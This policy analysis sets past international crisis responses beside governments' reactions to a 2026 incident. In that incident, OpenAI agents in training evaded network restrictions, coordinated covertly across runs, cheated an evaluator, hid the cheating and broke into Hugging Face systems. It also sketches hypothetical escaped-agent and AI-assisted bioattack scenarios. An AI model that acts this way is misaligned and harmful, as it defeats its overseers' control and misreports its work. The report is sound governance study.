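The table counts time from the date in the second column. "None" means that the shock led to no new binding international measure.

| Shock | Start | Disclosure | First joint act | Binding measure takes effect | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | Same day | Same day: coordinated sanctions | 1 day, under EU law | 4 days for the reserve freeze |
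| September 11 attacks | 11 September 2001 | Same day | 1 day: resolution 1368 | 17 days: resolution 1373 | 174 of 191 states had reported after 13 months |
| Failure of Lehman Brothers | 15 September 2008 | Same day | 3 days: larger swap lines | None | 23 days for the joint rate cuts |
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | 2 days | 9 days: G7 statement | 6 months: notification treaty | The IAEA had no detailed plan after a year |
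| Ozone hole | May 1985 | At the start, about 6 years after the losses accelerated | 2 years 4 months: Montreal Protocol | 3 years 7 months | First limits in July 1989 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | A month before the start | 46 days: G7 leaders' statement | 5 years 7 months: amended health regulations | 13 months for the first donor-funded COVAX doses |
| Three Mile Island | 28 March 1979 | Same day | Nearly 3 years: IAEA resolution on emergency assistance | None | First IAEA plant review in 1983 |
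| Fukushima | 11 March 2011 | Same day | 14 days: EU request for reactor tests | None | Tests began in June 2011 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | Same day for the attack, 7 months for the culprit | 7 months: US and allies blame North Korea | None | None |

The two binding measures that took effect within weeks came from the Security Council and the EU, which already had the power to bind their members. The fastest new treaty took six months. First joint acts were often much quicker, but they ranged from the central banks' dollar lending, which had immediate effects, to statements that contained no commitments.

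Some entries depend on judgement. The ozone response took about two years from the discovery of the hole, but 13 years from Molina and Rowland's warning. After Three Mile Island, smaller joint steps that attracted little notice may have preceded the IAEA resolution. The fifth clock, which tracks how long measures last, is still running for most of them.

### What nine selected cases can show

Six of the nine shocks led to a new binding measure or a lasting international institution. The next shock does not necessarily have a two-in-three chance of doing so, because these cases were not drawn at random from all shocks. Researchers and policymakers remember them because they were large or led to something. Chatham House chose its three case studies to represent different kinds of response, and all three were already global crises.

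Counting less famous incidents would greatly lower the share that led to agreements. GAO listed 151 occurrences of significant or potentially significant safety problems at reactors outside the United States between 1971 and 1985. In 1982, a fire at a nuclear plant in Soviet Armenia knocked out the plant's controls and its safety controls. The Soviet Union told other countries about it at a meeting in September 1983, and no treaty followed. Agreement would look very rare if researchers counted all such events and fairly common if they counted only the three best-known reactor accidents, so neither figure should be treated as a forecast for AI.

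The cases also influenced one another. Three Mile Island preceded the guidelines that became the treaties signed after Chernobyl, and those treaties left less to agree on after Fukushima. There are too few cases to separate the proposed causes. Five conditions that can each be present or absent have 32 possible combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Most people scoring the conditions already know how each case ended, so they can easily find "ready solutions" wherever a treaty followed.

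A few cases can still establish what is possible. Resolution 1373 shows that governments can create binding rules for the whole world in less than three weeks. A single counterexample can also rule out a supposed requirement. The ozone treaty, for example, shows that governments can reach an agreement without proof of what caused the problem. Documents can also show how an agreement came about. The Assistance Convention took wording from the IAEA's guidelines, which is direct evidence that preparation saved work, regardless of how many other cases followed the same pattern.

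More severe shocks also did not consistently lead to faster agreements. The Chernobyl explosion and its immediate effects killed about 30 people, far fewer than COVID-19, and led to two treaties in five months. The ozone hole had caused no identifiable deaths when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Severity can still matter when other conditions are similar. The IAEA and the legal problems of emergency assistance existed before and after Chernobyl, but governments made no progress on the proposed treaty until radioactive dust had crossed Europe.

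## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

After the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, governments issued statements and held meetings, and the United States and China made one narrow agreement. National leaders released their first joint text 62 days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. No international response by early December was binding. Two earlier cases help in judging whether this was slow for AI.

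### ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nothing had gone wrong, but millions of people could now see what language models could do. Over the following months, researchers and company heads warned that later models might threaten humanity. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit in June 2023. On 1 November, 336 days after the release, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to identify the risks they shared and to keep meeting. The declaration sets no rules for companies and has no legal force, but the United States and China both signed it. Neither country signed the two joint declarations that other governments issued after the Hugging Face incident.

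Governments responded much faster in the second case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and it produced sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same the next day. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act. By then X had announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

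Each regulator already had authority over a service that people in its own country were using, so none had to wait for the others. Their separate actions still had a combined effect, because a single company could change the product for everyone.

That approach works less well when a model causes trouble before its release. A regulator in Jakarta or London has no obvious power over how an American company tests an unreleased model on its own computers. Other governments can ask the company to be careful, restrict its access to their markets, or try to persuade the US government to act.

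### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access and communicated across test runs that were supposed to be separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. This account is from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which draws on both companies' disclosures and an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

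The day counts below start on 21 July, when OpenAI said its own models were responsible. Counting from May would add about two months.

The incident was unusually easy to respond to in one respect, because the responsible company identified itself within days. Governments took months to blame North Korea for WannaCry. But the known damage was limited, and both companies are American. In the first two months, no foreign government had to explain to its voters why a hospital or power grid had failed.

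On September 23, day 64, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The disclosure came too late to explain the first international responses. Albanese had signed a joint call for tighter control of AI two days earlier, and the Security Council had already scheduled its meeting for the 23rd.

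### Most of the responses came within nine days

| Day | Date | Response | Who took part | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 21 September | Brief on the incident | UN scientific panel of 40 experts | Advice, without recommendations |
| 62 | 21 September | Norwegian–Finnish call | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | Joint statement |
| 64 | 23 September | Security Council briefing | The Council's 15 members and outside speakers | No decision |
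| 66–67 | 25–26 September | Incident channel and dialogue | United States and China | Political agreement |
| 70 | 29 September | White House accord | US government and six companies | Places no duty on other states |
| 99 | 28 October | Virtual leaders' meeting | National leaders | No legal force |
| 111 | 9 November | Paris Declaration | Nine states and nine companies | Diplomatic statement |

### The Norwegian–Finnish call

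Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the call to control frontier AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces the text and lists its 22 signatories. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A 21st country had joined by the next day.

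The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

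The third request goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration. An institution that could convene states once a set threshold was reached would have the kind of standing authority that let the Security Council act quickly in 2001. But the leaders only asked UN members to "explore" such an institution, and the signatories promised nothing about their own conduct.

The signatories also had limited power over the companies they were addressing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. These include the two countries that dominate the technology and several others with important AI companies or research centres. The EU can make testing a condition of selling a model in Europe, but that would not necessarily cover a model that a company is still testing privately.

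### The UN panel's brief and its critics

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, published its first thematic brief on the same day as the call. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said researchers had long expected people to be at risk of losing control of an AI system if it has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. He said all three conditions had come together in a real system that summer.

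For the panel, the immediate lesson of the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields as options for governments.

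The choice between these readings affects who should act. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. They say that by concentrating on loss of control, it neglected the tested remedy of holding companies liable. They also criticise the panel's lack of transparency and ask why it chose this incident for its first brief.

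If the main problem was careless testing, American courts and regulators could deal with much of it without a treaty. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. But if training methods used across the industry produce agents that evade control, a lawsuit in one state is less likely to be enough, because developers elsewhere could have the same problem. The two explanations are compatible, and the panel mentioned both, but it gave more weight to the second, which was also more useful to diplomats looking for a reason to act together.

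### The Security Council meeting

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to convene ministers on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes the meeting as the Council's first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council must find a threat to peace before it can impose binding measures, and a similar argument could one day support such a finding. This meeting, however, was a briefing, where members hear speakers and state their positions.

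The speakers were Bengio and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. They disagreed about a good deal. Delangue warned against science-fiction imagery and wanted wider use of open-source AI, while Altman and Amodei both spoke of losing control. But all four wanted better reporting of AI incidents, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows:

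- Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Altman asked for fast systems to report and classify incidents, and for secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure.
- Amodei proposed a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for global security, alongside narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
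- Delangue suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step.

The company that caused an accident and the company that suffered it rarely ask the Security Council for similar things. In Kingdon's terms, the two companies and Bengio acted as policy entrepreneurs with a proposal small enough to adopt quickly. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, supported them, telling the Council that the executives were right that companies could not be left to prevent disaster alone. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain plans to make the control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards.

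### The United States and China

Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the afternoon of the Council meeting. On 25 and 26 September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal narrow, but it is the only response on the list in which the two leading AI powers made a new commitment to each other.

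A channel lets one government warn or question the other in an emergency. It does not limit what either country's companies may build, which probably made it easier to accept. The closest precedent, the Moscow–Washington hotline, took eight months to agree on. The AI channel took just over two months, after a far milder scare. The comparison slightly favors the AI case, since the hotline agreement also specified equipment and routes.

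American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, without any incident to prompt them.

Governments had several chances to follow up in late 2026. A US–China dialogue and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen were both scheduled for November, and the United States was due to host the G20 leaders near Miami on 14 and 15 December. APEC and the G20 both work through voluntary commitments and joint declarations. They could endorse common standards for reporting incidents or press governments to adopt them, but neither can impose a legal duty.

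On 29 September, day 70, the White House reached an accord with six AI companies. The accord was domestic policy and gave no other government a say in how the companies behave. It could still matter abroad, because most of the strongest models come from American companies, and a change in how they test a model affects everyone it might harm. The Biden administration had taken a similar approach in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety more than three months before the Bletchley summit.

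### The Paris Declaration

National leaders discussed AI again at a virtual meeting on 28 October. Twelve days later, on 9 November, leaders and chief executives signed a declaration in Paris. The signatories were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, together with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The French presidency published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch foreign ministry labels it a "diplomatic statement" in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026).

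The declaration has three parts. In the first, the signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would help a government compare one company's tests with another's, which is difficult when each company chooses its own testing and reporting methods.

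The second part covers responsibility. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where it is "appropriate and proportionate". They also promise mechanisms for shutting down model operations, including during training and internal use. This clause closely fits the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while in training and testing. But it applies only to operations within the developer's control, and in a serious loss of control, some operations might not be. Governments recognise that the law needs to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

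The wording is weakest on incident reporting, in the third part. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but on specifics they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Forty-seven days earlier, all four speakers had asked the Security Council for better reporting, but governments had still not agreed that a new mechanism was needed. They were firmer on whistleblowers, committing to offer confidential channels for employees and others who want to raise concerns about systemic risks.

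The text sets no deadlines or penalties and creates no secretariat to monitor signatories. It is therefore soft law at most, and its effect will depend on how companies and national regulators respond to it.

The list of signatories also does not show a clear growth in support. Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed the September call, signed the declaration in Paris. But only five of the call's 20 signatories also signed the declaration, and Germany, Australia and Singapore were among those that did not. This may reflect who attended the Paris meeting more than any change of mind. The declaration improved on the call by involving companies, with OpenAI and Anthropic making promises of their own. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

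### Did Washington and Beijing change their positions?

At an earlier Security Council meeting on AI, in September 2025, the American representative said the United States would "totally reject" all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that the representative also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. Axios (2025) concluded a few days later that if AI in future caused disasters, the United States might not join any global agreement to deal with them.

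Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expressed the same hostility in February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he complained that too many international forums, such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, maintained an atmosphere of fear.

The incident did not change this policy. In September 2026 Kratsios told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure, and that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In the same week President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026).

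The United States may have changed what it was willing to do outside the UN. Within three days of Kratsios's speech it had an AI incident channel with China, and within a week it had the accord with the six companies. Both arrangements left Washington in charge of its own companies and gave no international body authority over them, so American officials can cooperate on AI incidents without giving up the position they took in 2025. The Axios forecast has held up so far for broad agreements, since the United States signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration.

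China's position also stayed consistent. In 2025 its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, urged the Council to reach a consensus on global AI governance and to make AI development more inclusive. A year later its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation and equal attention to development and security, according to CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구"* (2026), a Korean-language report by the Chinese state broadcaster. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two powers as taking opposite positions in response to France, and Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also describes them as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails.

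However, China has given up little by supporting governance. As long as the United States blocks a global agreement, China can favour one in principle without having to accept inspections of its own laboratories. It did not sign the September call, in which leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that could enable verification.

### How much did the incident cause?

Most of the meetings that followed the July incident would have taken place anyway, so the timing alone does not show that the incident caused the September declarations. World leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly every September. The scientific panel was almost a year old when OpenAI made its announcement. In November 2025, eight months before the incident, Trump had already announced Xi's state visit.

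AI diplomacy was also already busy. Brookings, a Washington think tank, looked back on about six weeks of summits in a briefing for a meeting on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. G7 leaders had invited the heads of frontier AI companies to their meeting in Évian, and the UN had opened the first session of its Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July.

A government that became more worried about AI in the summer of 2026 could have been reacting to the incident, to public appeals or to the rapid progress of the models. On 16 July, the day Hugging Face reported the attack, Nobel laureates and other participants in an assembly in Rome released a declaration calling for a slower AI race. On 29 July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" that they could be close to automating AI research, according to the Arms Control Association's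 *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. They feared that AI capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them.

In the September call, leaders give two reasons for acting. They first refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which almost certainly means the Hugging Face attack and similar cases. In the next sentence, they refer to warnings from leading scientists and executives about the pace of development. They don't indicate which reason mattered more.

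The incident's influence on the panel is clearer. Its members could have chosen many subjects for their first brief, and they chose this one. The Council's agenda also changed. In September 2025 Bengio warned the Council about loss of human control, but most speakers talked about autonomous weapons, disinformation and the gap between rich and poor countries. In September 2026 loss of control was a main subject, and the chief executives of both companies involved in the attack attended to discuss it.

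The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's UN General Assembly debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations in 2022. Much of that rise must have come before July 2026, since the 2022 debate took place before the release of ChatGPT.

The incident probably affected what governments discussed more than when they met. The call, the Council speeches, the US–China deal and the Paris Declaration all bring up sharing incident reports, and a cyber attack by AI agents is an obvious reason to want that. The timing mostly followed the diplomatic calendar. Governments can issue a joint statement quickly, as the G7 leaders did nine days after Chernobyl, and they do not need a summit to do so. The leaders who signed the September call could have issued it in July or August if they had regarded the incident as an emergency. Støre and Stubb may have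 needed several weeks to recruit signatories, but the call came out on the eve of the General Assembly's high-level week, which suggests that they were also waiting for an audience.

The incident's effect is hardest to judge for the US–China channel. Without the incident, Trump and Xi would still have met and might still have agreed to talk about AI, as their governments had done in 2024. They would have been less likely to create a channel specifically for incidents. Records of the negotiations would help settle this, particularly if they showed that either government had proposed such a channel before July.

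Governments responded much faster than they did after Three Mile Island but more slowly than after Chernobyl. Nine states signed the Paris Declaration on day 111. Within 111 days of Chernobyl, experts had finished drafting two treaties.

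## Would a worse AI incident bring governments together or drive them apart?

A worse AI incident would probably bring governments together in some ways and drive them apart in others. Governments facing the same emergency have good reason to share information and help contain the damage, and they can often start within days. They find it much harder to agree on limits to AI development, because the United States and China each see the most capable models as a source of power over the other. The kind of incident also matters, since governments are far better prepared for a market crash than for software that no one can control.

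### Three hypothetical incidents

The table shows how three scenarios rate on the five conditions from past cases. All three are much worse than the Hugging Face attack, but none threatens humanity's survival. The ratings are judgements, and events could easily prove them wrong.

| | Agents disable infrastructure | AI-assisted biological attack | Financial cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | National cyber agencies, but no body with authority over the models | WHO for the disease, nobody for the AI | Central banks, the G20 and the Financial Stability Board |
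| Clear attribution | Days if the developer has records, otherwise months | Possibly never | Slow, but a rescue doesn't depend on it |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interests that favour cooperation | Mixed | Strong against terrorists, weak if governments suspect each other | Strong for saving the markets |
| Ready solutions | Repairs and software fixes | Outbreak control, some checks on DNA orders | Emergency lending |
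| Closest past case | Chernobyl or WannaCry | COVID-19 or September 11 | The 2008 crisis |
| Plausible first joint act | Shared technical warnings, then a leaders' statement | Statement of condemnation, after separate border closures | Central bank lending |

#### Agents disable infrastructure in several countries

Suppose AI agents escape from a company's test, spread through software that many utilities use, and shut down electricity and water in five countries over a weekend. An attacker has already tried something similar on a small scale. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told US senators about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations.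 The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

How quickly investigators could attribute an attack would depend on who was running the agents. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can check what the model did, and OpenAI took responsibility five days after Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. If criminals had downloaded the model and run it on stolen machines, investigators might need months, as they did after WannaCry.

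If the developer were known, the incident would resemble Chernobyl, where one identifiable source harmed several countries. National cyber agencies would probably exchange technical details within days, and leaders could issue a statement within a week or two. A treaty on reporting AI incidents might follow within months, since every government would want a warning next time and reporting takes little effort. Governments would find it much harder to agree on limits on how companies train and test agents, as they did with reactor safety standards in 1986.

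The public reaction would depend more on how much the attack disrupted daily life than on how clever it was. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression on people outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems. But the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

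The United States and China would each have some reason to help even if the damage was in the other country. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites scholars S. Alex Yang and Angela Huyue Zhang, who point out that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing would affect the whole world.

#### An AI-assisted biological attack

Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus and releases it in an airport. WHO could declare an emergency quickly, as it did for Ebola in May 2026. Governments would probably close their borders at about the same time, each acting alone.

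Perhaps nobody would know for a long time that the release was deliberate, let alone that AI had helped. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* observes that pathogens spread faster than information about their origins. An AI company could search its records, but it might have deleted the relevant conversations or never recognised them as dangerous. Attackers could also spread their questions over several accounts, or use a downloaded model that leaves no records with any company.

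COVID-19 is therefore the closest precedent, with the added danger that governments might suspect each other of running biological weapons programmes. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned these weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors who could check whether the suspicions were true.

If a terrorist group convincingly claimed responsibility, the politics would be more like those after the September 11 attacks. No permanent member of the Security Council would want to defend the group. The Council could, possibly within weeks, order all states to make sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders, because some sellers already do this voluntarily. A binding rule on AI models would be less likely, since it would mainly affect American and Chinese companies.

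#### A financial cascade

Suppose many banks and funds manage their money with agents built on the same two or three models. If those models share a flaw, the agents may all sell the same assets in the same hour. Falling prices then make them sell more, and lenders stop lending because they can't tell which borrowers are still solvent. Chatham House lists markets frozen by cascading AI failures as one form an AI crisis could take.

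Governments are best prepared for an AI incident that sets off a financial panic. Central banks can lend without knowing what caused the panic, and they already have swap lines with one another. They could act together within days, as they did after Lehman Brothers failed. Finding the cause would take longer. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9%, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation.

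Central banks could respond quickly partly because they would not have to deal with AI. Bank supervisors might later limit how many banks can depend on one model, but neither response would change how companies develop frontier AI. Even reporting such risks across borders might need a separate US–China understanding. Participants in a July 2026 Brookings discussion named systemic risk reporting in finance as one of the subjects on which the two countries would have to cooperate before the UN could achieve much.

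### The case that a crisis would bring governments together

Chatham House argues that rivalry makes binding coordination on much of AI close to impossible at present, but that a crisis would force faster decisions and make it harder for governments to veto agreements. In normal times a government can block international rules with little political risk, because few voters follow the negotiations. During an emergency, voters and allies may blame that government for the next disaster. On this argument, self-interest would be enough to make leaders cooperate, because inaction would be riskier for them than agreement.

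Recent American policy suggests that official positions can change quickly. The Trump administration generally favoured deregulation. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model whose hacking ability worried officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department placed two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes this as part of a turn towards a kind of regulation the government had indicated it would avoid. The government changed course without a disaster forcing it to, so it could presumably do so after a blackout.

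The United States and China have also reached small agreements without a disaster. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to begin talks on AI. On 21 July, the day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that a meeting was already planned. The incident therefore cannot have caused the talks. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the two governments created the AI incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

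In November, Trump and Xi went a little further and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These contacts would matter in a crisis because officials would already know whom to call, as Western officials did when Russia invaded Ukraine.

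Chatham House says that crises frequently produce governance of some kind, but that a system built without preparation may be badly designed and prone to failure. Its two examples, the responses to Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis, are both well-known successes.

### The case against relying on a shock

Leicht thinks that hopes for a "wake-up call" are usually too vague. People propose policies that have no chance today and, when challenged, reply that an AI-driven shock will change the politics. They rarely work out which event would do this or why it would favour their own policy. Leicht compares them to French defence planners in the 1930s. France responded to the German threat by completing the Maginot Line fortifications in 1938, but German forces went around them in 1940.

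Useful shocks may also be rarer than people expect. Safeguards may stop amateurs from misusing AI, so the first attackers to succeed are well resourced and cause great harm. Near misses get little attention, in Leicht's view, and job losses may build up too slowly to produce a single alarming moment. When a disaster happens, investigators may discover AI's role only after the public has moved on. Governments would then tighten security at power companies or buy more vaccines instead of regulating AI models.

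Leicht also warns that the first AI shock might concern something quite different, such as a fake video that causes a stock market panic. Politicians would take positions and pass laws on that subject. Later shocks would have less effect because the sides had already formed, a problem Leicht calls having "only one shot".

The events of 2026 contradict part of this argument. The Hugging Face attack did limited damage, yet it led to discussions in the Security Council and the US Senate. Near misses can therefore attract attention, though they have not yet produced binding international rules, which fits Leicht's broader point. The "one shot" claim is weaker, because the accident at Three Mile Island did not use up the chance for nuclear treaties and even helped prepare those signed after Chernobyl.

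#### Would people want less AI afterwards?

Some supporters of a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, set stricter tests for a warning shot. The event must be vivid, sudden and unexpected, and it must come early enough for governments to respond. It must also lead people to blame AI and become hostile to its further development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. These supporters think it quite plausible that no event will meet all these tests.

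Hostility to the technology is a useful addition to the five conditions from past cases, and an AI incident may not produce it. After a biological attack, scientists would use AI to design vaccines, and the public might want more of it. After a cyberattack, companies would sell AI defences. Anthropic has already defended continued development by arguing that the abilities hackers misused in its Claude model are also crucial for defence. Military uses may also increase support for AI. Ukraine presents its ground robots as a way to save soldiers' lives, and people in other countries may want their own armies to have them.

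People can also get used to a danger. Police drones dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any warning shot would therefore come from a much weaker system, and AI companies could blame the incident on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping to make a bioweapon, a company might say that the solution was a smarter model that could recognise the trick.

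The site also argues that the world is not ready to use a warning. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable cause and redesign the craft. AI developers don't understand their models nearly as well, and they often retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though experts could not rule out a laboratory leak.

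#### What would count as success

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as success. The standard in *If Anyone Builds It* is whether a shock stops the race to superintelligence, and few of the plausible disasters would do that. Chatham House would count more modest rules as progress. A treaty on reporting AI incidents would look like a failure by the first standard, though it would be faster and more binding than anything governments agreed on in 2026.

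Defenders of the crisis argument can add that governments have often acted before they fully understood a problem, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Critics can reply that modest agreements, like the Maginot Line, might reassure governments without protecting them. This objection is stronger against a treaty that only requires reports than against one that lets someone act on them.

If Anyone Builds It offers a precedent for a much larger reaction. After September 11, the United States invaded Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to topple its government. Politicians could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people in several governments were ready beforehand. The example shows that prepared people can use a crisis for a purpose that has little to do with its cause, though it offers little reassurance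 about the quality of decisions after a shock. Chatham House and Leicht also recommend preparation, so the two sides disagree more about what to expect than about what to do now.

### How an incident could divide governments

Countries rarely suspect an attack when a neighbour's reactor catches fire, but they might if a neighbour's AI agents caused damage. If a rival's agents shut down a country's power grid, the country's government would have to decide whether the rival had lost control of them or was pretending it had. The rival could offer detailed records as proof of an accident, but these might reveal how its best models work and which security holes the agents had used. It would therefore have reason to hand over as little as possible, which would make it look guilty.

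A hotline would help only if the person answering it had reliable information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in both Washington and Beijing, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, and officials with authority lack specialists who can evaluate the models. Governments may also misread each other's motives. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026).

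Secrecy would make all this worse. At the September Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim said policymakers did not know the full scale of incidents involving AI agents because companies might never report many of them.

#### Cutting off allies

The US export controls of June 2026 show that fear of AI can divide allies too. They barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreign employees of American companies and experts defending allied computer systems. The EU had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, and lost that access within days of being offered it. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone. The US government later let a small group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

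Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a common crisis. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that foreign governments could conclude that they should not build their future on American AI. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that many of them already wanted more control over their own technology. If Washington reacted to a disaster the same way, its allies might lose access to tools they needed for their defence and turn to other suppliers.

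#### A spending race like the one after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but the rocket that carried it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had increased funding for science education. A treaty on the peaceful use of space did not follow until 1967.

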